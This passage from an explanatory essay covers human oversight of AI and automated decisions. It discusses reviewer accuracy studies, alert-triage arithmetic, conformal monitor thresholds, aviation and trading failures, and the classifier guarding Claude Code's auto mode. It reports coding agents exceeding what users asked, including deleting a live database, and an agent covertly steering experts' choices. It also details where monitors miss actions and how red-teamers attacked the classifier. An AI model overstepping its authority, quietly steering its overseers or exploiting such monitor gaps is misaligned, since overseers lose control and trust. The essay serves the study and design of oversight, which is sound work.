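Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested this for pretrial release, where American courts use statistical scores to help decide whether a defendant should await trial in jail. Participants recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk read descriptions of defendants and predicted how risky it would be to release them. They were paid for accuracy. Some also saw a risk-assessment model's prediction, but they still predicted less accurately than the model did alone. They couldn't judge their own accuracy or the model's. The model's scores also moved their predictions up for black defendants and down for white ones. A reviewer can thus add errors,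 including unfair ones, to a machine's decisions.

The participants weren't judges, who have more training and more at stake. But their failure to tell good predictions from bad ones would be worrying in any reviewer, because someone who can't do that can't know when to override. A follow-up study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021), found that seeing a risk score meant only to inform the decision also changed how much weight lay participants gave to risk compared with other considerations.

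Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The loss came mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options. Combinations tended to do better than the person alone when the person outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the person. This is probably because a person who is better at the task is also better at knowing when to ignore the advice. The pattern is a problem for oversight because organisations usually bring in AI where it outperforms their staff.

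However, a reviewer can lower average accuracy and still be worth having. One who makes a hospital's dosing slightly worse on ordinary days, but stops the one dose in ten thousand that would kill a patient, is an example. Few experiments include failures that rare, so the pooled result doesn't settle whether human review prevents them. The 1,053-tester study offers more direct evidence, and it is discouraging.

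Recent work extends the evidence to experts and to decisions with no single right answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code estimating the effect of an advice programme on farms, then recommended whether to expand or end it. The analysis involved four choices between two defensible options, such as how to measure productivity. Without telling the participants, the researchers had the agent make the best honest case for one option, chosen by coin flip.

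Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The agent's effect on that recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But the options assigned to the agent on the four earlier choices were enough to predict the final recommendation correctly 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

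Following the agent wasn't a mistake in any single case, because both options were reasonable, but it is still a problem for oversight. Managers and courts treat an expert's signature as evidence that the expert has considered the matter independently, and here a coin flip had largely determined the decisions. A reviewer checking the analysis for errors would have found none.

Some participants may have had no view of their own. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. Yet when participants had already chosen a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. The trial had other limits. It used a single task with artificial data, the subject was new to the participants, and the agent was instructed to take a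 side. But in a comparison test, an agent without that instruction still picked the same set of options in 91% of runs, so analysts in many organisations could all lean the same way without knowing it.

People can fail to notice this kind of influence even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter also describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed the listed price as closely as students' valuations did, but the students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it. Overseers' own accounts are therefore poor evidence of whether they judged independently.

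### When an explanation helps the reviewer

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether reviewers catch more mistakes when the machine explains its decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of written reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. People who don't examine an explanation can mistake it for evidence of competence and trust the answer more.

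Vasconcelos and colleagues found the opposite under some conditions in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Their participants solved mazes with an AI's help, and the researchers varied how hard the maze was and how easy the explanation was to check. Finding the way out of a large maze takes a long time, but checking a marked path takes a few seconds. In hard mazes, explanations that were easy to check made people less likely to accept wrong answers. In easy mazes they made little difference, because people could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the path.

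The difference is how much effort checking takes. Trusting the Tool also concludes from this literature that explanations reduce overreliance when verifying the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and a good explanation reduces that effort. Many existing explanations disappoint because they don't make checking easier. A doctor who learns that the sepsis model relied on blood pressure, for example, still has to work out the right dose. A note that the dose exceeds the maximum for the patient's weight would explain much less of the model but be much more useful, because the doctor could confirm it at once.

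Permission prompts could follow the same principle. The full text of a long command shows exactly what the agent would run, but working out its consequences may take a reviewer longer than writing the command would have. A list of the files the command would delete takes a moment to check, provided that something other than the agent produces the list.

Some opaque decisions can't be checked quickly, such as a judgement that an applicant will repay a loan in ten years' time. In such cases an explanation is more likely to persuade people than to expose a mistake. One alternative is to have people decide before they see the machine's recommendation, which Trusting the Tool notes reduces overreliance. The doctors in the sepsis study did this, which may be another reason they caught as much as they did. But people then have to do the whole task every time, which removes most of the speed for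 which the organisation adopted the machine.

### Review in seconds

Everything so far assumes that the reviewer has time to look. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of the news organisation ProPublica, documents a case where reviewers had almost no time. Cigna, a large American health insurer, used software that compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for it. When they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. Former doctors at the company described signing denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed the account,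 saying that the system sped up payment for routine claims and denied nobody care because the reviews came after treatment.

Cigna's software relied on a list of accepted treatments that any of the doctors could have understood, but they didn't have time to read the file, which might have contained a reason to pay despite the mismatch. When an organisation sets too fast a pace, even decisions that are easy to understand can go unexamined.

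For *"Lavender"* (2024), an article for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to the military wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

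If the officers' account is accurate, human review could catch an error only when the system had marked a woman. Every man the system had wrongly identified would pass. More attentive officers would not have changed this without more time or a different question to answer.

Most organisations spend far longer than 1.2 seconds reviewing each decision, but the volume of machine output pushes them towards that speed. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that summarise and track the agents' work, so they increasingly oversee it through other software.

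Requiring human approval for more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds this by modelling a reviewer whose attention declines with every request. The result comes from a calculation with no human subjects, and it depends on how quickly attention is assumed to fade. The testers' fall from 17% to 5% suggests that attention can fade within a single session.

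## Choosing which decisions a person reviews, and when

Reviewers' attention declines over a day, so an organisation has to choose in advance which decisions get it. Before the system goes live, the organisation can sort the system's actions into classes and decide, for each class, whether a person approves the action beforehand, watches it happen or audits it later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across several organisations, leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy. It reserves human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or external, or about which the system has low confidence.

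### Sorting by severity, reversibility and time

Severity is how much harm an action would do if it were wrong, and the worst realistic outcome is a better guide to it than the usual outcome. Reversibility depends on whether someone can undo the action, how long that would take and what would happen in the meantime. Grigorev's database had automatic backups, but the command that deleted the database deleted those too. A backup makes an action reversible only if the action can't affect the backup and somebody has practised restoring from it. The time available is how long the action can wait before the delay does harm.

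| Action | Harm if wrong | Way to undo it | How long it can wait | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a live database | Severe | Uncertain | Hours or days | Approval beforehand |
| Adjusting a drug dose within set limits | Severe | Partial, if someone notices soon | Minutes | Live monitoring with a veto |
| Refusing a loan | Moderate | Appeal | Days | Approval for borderline cases, audit for the rest |
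| Editing a document that keeps old versions | Minor | Restore the old version | Hours | Later audit of a sample |
| Braking to avoid a crash | Severe | None | Under a second | Limits set beforehand, audit after each event |

It helps to consider first how quickly a decision must be made, because a short deadline rules out some kinds of review. A person can't approve emergency braking in time, however bad a mistake would be. If an action can wait and a mistake would cause severe, irreversible harm, a person should approve it beforehand. Live monitoring may be enough if someone would notice a mistake in time to undo it.

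Live monitoring also needs an overseer who can step in. Gaube and colleagues point out that this depends on how often the overseer has to intervene and how much effort and money each intervention takes. A nurse who can stop either of two infusion pumps may not reach the right one in time when watching 40, in which case the hospital should narrow the range of doses the pumps can give without approval.

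Sorting actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up. One wrong email to a customer is a minor error, but 10,000 are a serious one, so a person should approve the batch. An agent can also reach a severe outcome through steps that each look minor. Grigorev's agent first swapped a file, which was easy to undo, but the swap made a routine clean-up command disastrous. A person should approve the step that makes the change permanent, after seeing what the earlier steps did.

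The organisation should define the classes of decisions in writing, with examples, because reviewers may not agree on what is dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a language model played three reviewers, each labelling the same 125 actions by coding agents. It called 45 of them safe as the "cautious" reviewer and 87 as the "pragmatic" one. Real reviewers might differ more or less than these simulated ones, but without a written rule the outcome could depend on who is on shift.

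Within a class, reviewers should first see the cases with the highest expected harm, meaning the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause. A 20% chance of misnaming a file matters less than a 2% chance of wiping a disk. *CASEL* (2026), a paper on a method for deciding which of an agent's actions to carry out directly, compared this ranking with one based only on the chance of error. Ranking by expected harm roughly halved the harm from actions carried out directly, across different amounts of review.

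### Matching the alerts to the reviewers

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The company has ten reviewers, who each work eight hours a day and need 2.4 minutes to check an action properly. Each can check 200 actions a day, so the team can check 2,000. Checking everything would take 500 reviewers. If the ten picked their 2,000 actions at random, they would see about two of the harmful ones.

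The company therefore puts an automated screen in front of them. The screen flags 90% of harmful actions, and the workload depends almost entirely on how many acceptable actions it flags as well:

| | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Acceptable actions flagged | 999 | 4,995 |
| Total sent to reviewers | 1,089 | 5,085 |
| Share of flagged actions that are harmful | 8% | 2% |
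| Share of the team's capacity | 54% | 254% |

With 1% false positives, the team has time to review every flagged action. If the reviewers catch 80% of the 90 harmful ones, they stop 72 and approve 18. The screen misses another 10, so 28 harmful actions go ahead that day. If the reviewers catch only 14%, about the rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they stop 13 and 87 go ahead. The screen, the staff and the number of completed reviews are the same in both cases.

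With a 5% false positive rate, there are two and a half times as many flagged actions as the team can check. Reviewing all of them would leave 57 seconds for each. If reviewers instead checked a random 2,000 properly, they would see about 35 harmful actions and stop 28, assuming they catch 80%. Reviewing every flagged action quickly would stop more only if they still caught over 31% of the harmful ones. Checking the highest-scored actions first should work better than choosing at random, provided higher scores mean an action is more likely to be harmful.

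That still leaves 3,085 flagged actions that nobody has checked. Letting them go ahead defeats the purpose of flagging them, but blocking them would stop about 3,000 acceptable actions a day. A company in this position needs a better screen, more reviewers or another automated check between the screen and the reviewers.

This team could handle a false positive rate of at most 1.9%, but planning for that rate would be unwise because alerts don't arrive evenly. The ten reviewers can check 250 actions an hour, so if half of the day's 1,089 alerts came in within two hours, a queue would form even though the day's alerts would fill barely half of the team's time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for sending a case to an expert depend on how busy the experts are. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each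 level of risk.

The team could also use its spare time to check 900 unflagged actions a day at random, and would find a harmful one about every 11 days. That is slow, but otherwise the company might never learn what the screen misses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests keeping some decisions for people to make themselves, which preserves the skills that Bainbridge warned automation would erode.

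Whether a flagged action is worth a reviewer's time depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Oversight Has a Capacity* assigns a penalty of 50 to allowing an action that should have been blocked, and a penalty of 1 to an unnecessary review. With these penalties and a perfect reviewer, review is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 2%. The threshold rises to 2.5% for a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions, and to roughly 14% for one who catches 14%. If 8% of alerts are harmful, the average alert is therefore worth sending to a reviewer who catches at least 80%, but not to one who catches 14%. If just under 2% are harmful, the average alert isn't worth sending to any of these reviewers.

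The 50-to-1 ratio is a choice, and it is probably far too low for a live database. But raising it doesn't give reviewers more time. In one run of *Oversight Has a Capacity*'s model of a tiring reviewer, the safest policy sent 72% of actions for review and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action for review let 39% of the dangerous ones through. The actions were deliberately hard, so these percentages wouldn't carry over to a real team.

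### Handing over the cases where a person helps

A system can also help choose which cases people review. In selective prediction, it decides the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. The designer sets a limit on the error rate among the cases the system decides, then looks for the threshold that lets it decide as many as possible within that limit.

Selective prediction ignores whether the person would do any better. If a head scan is too blurred for anyone to read, a radiologist's guess may be no better than the system's. Learning to defer takes this into account by estimating how likely each of them is to be wrong about the case. In its simplest form, the objective is to choose a rule d that does the following:

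minimise the average of (1 − d(x))·m(x) + d(x)·(h(x) + c)

Here x is a case, and d(x) is 1 if the system hands it over to a person and 0 if it doesn't. The expected loss from mistakes is m(x) if the machine decides and h(x) if the person does, and c is the cost of the person's time. The best rule is to hand over a case whenever m(x) is greater than h(x) + c. With the blurred scan, m and h are about equal, so under this rule the machine decides. A hospital should probably order another scan instead, but somebody would have to add that option to the formula.

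The formula also treats h(x) as fixed, although reviewers get worse as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the person's accuracy vary with the number of cases already reviewed. It then maximises the accuracy of the final decisions while keeping the person's workload between a lower and an upper limit. Individual limits matter as well as a total budget, since a hospital can't send every scan to its best radiologist. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) observes that under a total budget alone, every task could go to one cheap model that performs well.

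Both approaches need an estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong. The system's own confidence is the obvious source, but it can be misleading. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that answers a network gives with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time. A network trained only on images from one scanner may be just as confident about images from a new scanner that it interprets poorly. Confidence can also be about the wrong question. A coding agent may be correctly confident that a command will delete a platform, but that confidence doesn't indicate whether anyone wants the platform deleted.

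One alternative is to ask the system the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a system that answers a multiple-choice question with B seven times and C three times. The split is a reason to send the question to a person. But ten identical answers can all be wrong, and counting answers can't reveal the right one if it never appears among the samples.

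Routing by confidence can also send people more cases than they can review. *READY or Not* (2026) tested agents that could answer yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". Across 496 policies, routing by confidence alone sent people an average of 53% of cases. Policies that sent people every "indeterminate" answer, along with any yes or no below the confidence threshold, averaged 49%. At the lower rate, the ten reviewers in the example above would still receive 49,000 cases a day.

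In some uncertain cases, the system should ask the user a question instead of sending the decision for review. In *CASEL*'s tests, 10% of actions lacked information about what the user wanted. Asking for clarification on about 10% of actions cut one measure of harm from 19.1% to 8.4%. However, the researchers created the signal that triggered the questions by adding random noise to the true answer about whether information was missing. A real system would have to detect missing information itself.

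A system that learns when to defer can also fail to learn from its mistakes in the cases it keeps. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* considers a system that learns from experts' feedback, which it gets only on the cases it hands over. If a loan system never hands over applications from self-employed people, nobody corrects its mistakes about them, so it gets no feedback that would teach it to start handing them over. Reviewing a small random sample of the cases it keeps would help, but would take some reviewing time.

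### Setting a threshold from past harmful cases

If the company wants its screen to miss no more than 5% of harmful actions, it can use past cases to choose the threshold through conformal calibration, which works even if the scores don't correspond to real probabilities.

The company collects n past actions that it knows were harmful, runs the monitor on them and lists their scores from lowest to highest. It picks the largest share of harmful actions it is willing to miss, α, and calculates

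k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The threshold is the k-th lowest score on the list, and the monitor flags any new action that scores at least that much. With 199 past cases and α = 0.05, k is 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

This works because the next harmful action, if it is no different in kind from the other 199, is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 200 scores. The monitor misses it only if it scores below the threshold, the tenth-lowest of the original 199 scores, which puts it in one of the bottom ten places. The chance of that is 10 in 200, or 5%. Ties can only lower this chance, because the monitor flags an action that scores exactly the threshold.

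If k is zero, there are too few cases to support any threshold, and the monitor has to flag everything. The company needs at least 19 past harmful cases for a 5% limit and at least 99 for a 1% limit. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 cases that the company might have collected. With the set it has, the long-run miss rate would typically be between 2% and 8%.

The method doesn't limit false alarms. If 5% of acceptable actions also reach the tenth-lowest score, the company again gets about 5,000 alerts a day. With a given monitor, the company can set either the miss rate or the workload, and must accept whatever the other turns out to be.

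How strict a percentage limit is also depends on what it is a percentage of. *CORA* (2026) uses a related method for agents that operate mobile phone apps, but it limits harmful actions that go ahead as a share of all actions, with 1% as its example. Only 0.1% of actions in the company above are harmful, so the company could meet that limit by flagging nothing. To let through at most five harmful actions out of 100,000 actions, it would need a limit of 0.005%, and *CORA*'s formula would then require at least 19,999 past actions with known outcomes.

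All of this assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order in which the cases could have arrived is equally likely. The guarantee no longer holds when the developer replaces the model, when the agents get a new kind of task, or when attackers learn what the monitor misses. The company then needs fresh cases, and should treat the 5% as a guess until it has them.

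Even without any such change, the past cases may be unrepresentative. A company mostly knows about the harmful actions that somebody caught, and those are probably the easier ones to catch. If the harder ones are missing from the 199, the threshold will be too high and the true miss rate will be above 5%.

Cases from the same run of an agent cause another problem, because they resemble each other. If the 199 harmful actions came from five incidents, they carry much less information than 199 actions from separate incidents. For this reason, *AEGIS* (2026), which applies conformal thresholds to robots, reports how often its alarm went off instead of relying on the theoretical rate. *CASEL* avoids the problem by taking a single random step from each of 40,000 runs. Even with that much data, its stricter method could not certify a risk limit below 0.014, although the true risk at that setting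 was 0.0035.

A monitor can also have a low average miss rate but miss many cases of one kind of harm. If data leaks make up a tenth of harmful actions, a monitor could miss half of all leaks and still miss only 5% of harmful actions overall. *AEGIS* sets a separate threshold for each level of difficulty with enough cases, and a shared one for the rest. The company could do the same for each kind of harm, starting with the most severe.

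### Settling who decides when there is no time to interpret

A person and a machine may disagree when there is no time for review. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft independently of air traffic control. When a collision is close, it issues an advisory to the pilots, such as to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their advisories so the aircraft move apart. Engineers understand how TCAS works, but pilots can't retrace its calculation in the half minute they may have, so the advisory is opaque to them.

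On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying towards the same point at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an instruction to the Tupolev crew to descend |
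| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 21:34:59 | A Tupolev pilot points out the advisory, and the pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev, which is still descending |
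| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction while the other crew followed TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller was working alone at two desks, was also handling a third aircraft, and did not know about either TCAS advisory. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, believes that the Tupolev crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller's instruction hadn't come first.

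International guidance covered this conflict, but the crew's rules did not state it clearly. In 1997, ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, circulated training objectives stating that pilots should follow the advisory over a controller's contrary instruction. The Tupolev's operating manual banned manoeuvres against an advisory but also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. The investigators called the rules "incomplete and partially contradictory" and listed them among the causes.

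The current rule leaves pilots much less to decide. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires them to follow an advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller also stops being responsible for keeping the affected aircraft apart, and the rule specifies when that responsibility returns.

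TCAS has priority here because it has an advantage over the controller. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* explains that the system updates every second and coordinates both aircraft, so its protection depends on both crews obeying. A pilot who overrides it defeats the manoeuvre that the other crew is relying on. This is a reason to trust a well-tested system with one narrow task, but not every AI system that works faster than people. Where an organisation has less evidence that the machine is right, it may do better to give the person priority, or to default to a safe state, such as a halt, whenever the two disagree. Whichever it chooses, it has to decide beforehand and tell everyone involved.

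Pilots still don't always follow TCAS advisories. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski) used European radar data covering nine million flight hours and classed only 38% of advisories as followed. Part of the gap may come from the method, because an aircraft can need more than eight seconds to reach the required rate of climb or descent even when its pilot reacts normally. Compliance was much better after 12 seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly, and the study didn't investigate why. A later edition, *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), found that following the advisories did increase the vertical distance between the aircraft. Airbus now offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and the pilots' flight guidance to help crews fly advisories correctly.

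## Checking an action before it is carried out

In pre-decision validation, something outside an AI system tests a proposed action and its likely consequences before the action takes effect. The test does not require an explanation of why the system proposed the action, just as a bank's computer can refuse a payment that would overdraw an account regardless of its purpose.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Time needed | What it misses |
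|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The action stays within a set size, price, rate or scope | Well under a second | Harm inside the limit |
| Dry run or simulation | The action has acceptable effects on a copy or a model | Seconds to hours | Differences between the copy and the real system |
| Second model as judge | Another model found no reason to block the action | Usually seconds | Whatever that model misjudges or doesn't see |
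| Trusted controller | A simple backup can still bring the machine to a safe state | Milliseconds, repeated constantly | Dangers that its sensors or assumptions leave out |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds in every case the statement covers | Seconds to hours to check, often far longer to write | Anything the statement leaves out |

### Fixed limits at machine speed

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty order router, the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an old function that should have been removed.

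Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The new code reused the switch that turned the function on, so when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, the old function ran and kept sending small orders long after the originals were complete. The server made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes.

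A program could have caught this without any of that history by comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. The mismatch was huge, and the SEC lists this comparison among the controls Knight lacked. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If these built up at a steady rate, the account passed its limit in about a second.

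Knight's staff had several chances to step in. An internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. After it opened, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to malfunction too. Knight had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system.

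American rules already required automatic limits on orders. The market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange. A broker's controls must reject any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders that exceed set limits on price or size, individually or over a short period. The broker must keep direct control of these checks and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

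The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that the checks must be automated if any electronic system helps carry out the trade. Brokers choose their own thresholds but should be able to show why they chose them and how they keep them up to date. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

A hospital could limit the dose an AI system may give, and a company could limit how many files an agent may delete in an hour. These limits are predictable and take few resources to run, but they don't stop mistakes that fall within them. A maximum dose stops a tenfold overdose but not a normal dose of the wrong drug. Exceptions also weaken these limits. Knight had a control on prices, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders. Such gaps persist. *Market Access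 Rule*, from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, lists firms' failures to apply price controls to some types of order.

### Dry runs and simulation

A dry run shows what an action would change without carrying it out. Terraform, the tool Grigorev's agent used, can list everything a command would create, alter or delete. Such a list would have included the live course platform, and anyone who recognised the name could have stopped the command, even without knowing about the swapped file.

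In a simulation, the action runs on a copy of the system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to score coding agents. Each task had a list of items the agent should change and a list of items it had to leave alone. The agent worked in a sealed environment with real or imitation tools, and a program compared the state before and after. An organisation could run the same comparison before letting a real action proceed. The comparison requires no language model or judgement when it runs, but someone has to write the two lists first.

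The results suggest that this would be worthwhile. When the researchers made instructions vague, the agents mostly guessed. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong item, went further than necessary or did both in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted.

A simulation is only informative if the copy behaves like the original. A real patient with an unusual condition may react to a dose differently than the simulation's equations predict. The real system can also change after the dry run, so a list of deletions that was correct in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. Some effects, such as how a customer will respond to an email, can't be simulated realistically. If people have to read the results, a long enough list will again tire them.

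### A second model as judge

It is hard to write a fixed rule for whether a command goes beyond what the user asked, because that depends on what the user wrote. A language model can read the request and compare it with the command. Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the 1,053-tester study, does this. Anthropic's documentation describes the following process as of late 2026:

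1. Fixed rules apply first. A rule that the user or organisation has written can block an action, allow it or require a person's approval. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program.
2. Actions that only read information go ahead without further review, and so do edits to files in the project folder. Protected files are an exception.
3. A second model, called the classifier, reviews nearly everything else and allows or blocks it.
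4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. Approving the waiting action turns auto mode back on.

The last step needs someone at the keyboard. Auto mode originally ended an unattended run at that point. It now keeps the action blocked but lets the agent continue working, so an organisation that wants the agent to stop has to arrange this itself.

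The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also left out the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, because a web page might contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching agents that exceeded their authority.

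Under this design, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts directly, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes to code.

In the original design, the classifier first made a quick yes-or-no judgement and then reasoned at length about any action it flagged. The quick judgement alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the longer reasoning reduced this to 0.4%. But the longer reasoning raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had written as permission.

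Data exfiltration, meaning sending private code or data somewhere untrusted, is the only category of action that Anthropic's auto mode blocks by default whatever the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Auto mode also blocks many other actions, such as mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to live systems, but users can clear these blocks by describing the exact action. A general request like "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Organisations can add their own absolute prohibitions, but if they replace the built-in list without copying its rules, they also delete the one on exfiltration. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule at the first step, because the classifier can't override it.

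Some companies combine the two. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, who ban the most dangerous deletion commands outright and leave the rest to the classifier. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they are better evidence of how people use auto mode than of how well it works.

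### An independent test of auto mode

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of auto mode on 128 requests with a clear aim but an unclear scope. The requests were to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Some named a single item, while others were as vague as "those stale items could use attention". For each request, a fixed policy determined which items the agent could touch.

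The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those:

| | Actions beyond the request | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70% |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Total | 142 | 115 | 81% |

It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions. The agent completed 32.8% of the requests safely with auto mode on, and 29.7% with no check.

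Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. They used one model and simulated systems, and some misses occurred because the agent couldn't find the command it expected and edited a data file instead. Tasks that involved clearing out stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, but without them the miss rate would still have been 64%. The test suggests that a classifier can be good at recognising flagrant commands but poor at working out whose job or file a command affects.

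Since then, auto mode's classifier has moved to a newer model by default, and its list of blocked actions has become more specific. One entry covers commands that would affect other users' jobs on a shared cluster. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier, then strengthened it and had Apollo attack it again. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making the improvements, but on a set Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed.

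Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious, so this improvement may not carry over to innocent but vague requests. Most edits inside the project folder still skip the classifier, as they did in the test. The classifier is also a language model, and nobody can fully follow its decisions either. If the classifier and the agent tend to misread requests in the same way, adding the classifier will help less than one would expect from its catch rate.

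### A simple controller that takes over

When a system blocks a bad action, it sometimes needs a safe one to take its place. A car that rejects a dangerous steering command, for example, still has to steer. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a solution in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the machine most of the time. A much simpler one, which engineers can test thoroughly or prove correct, takes over before the machine reaches a state it couldn't recover from.

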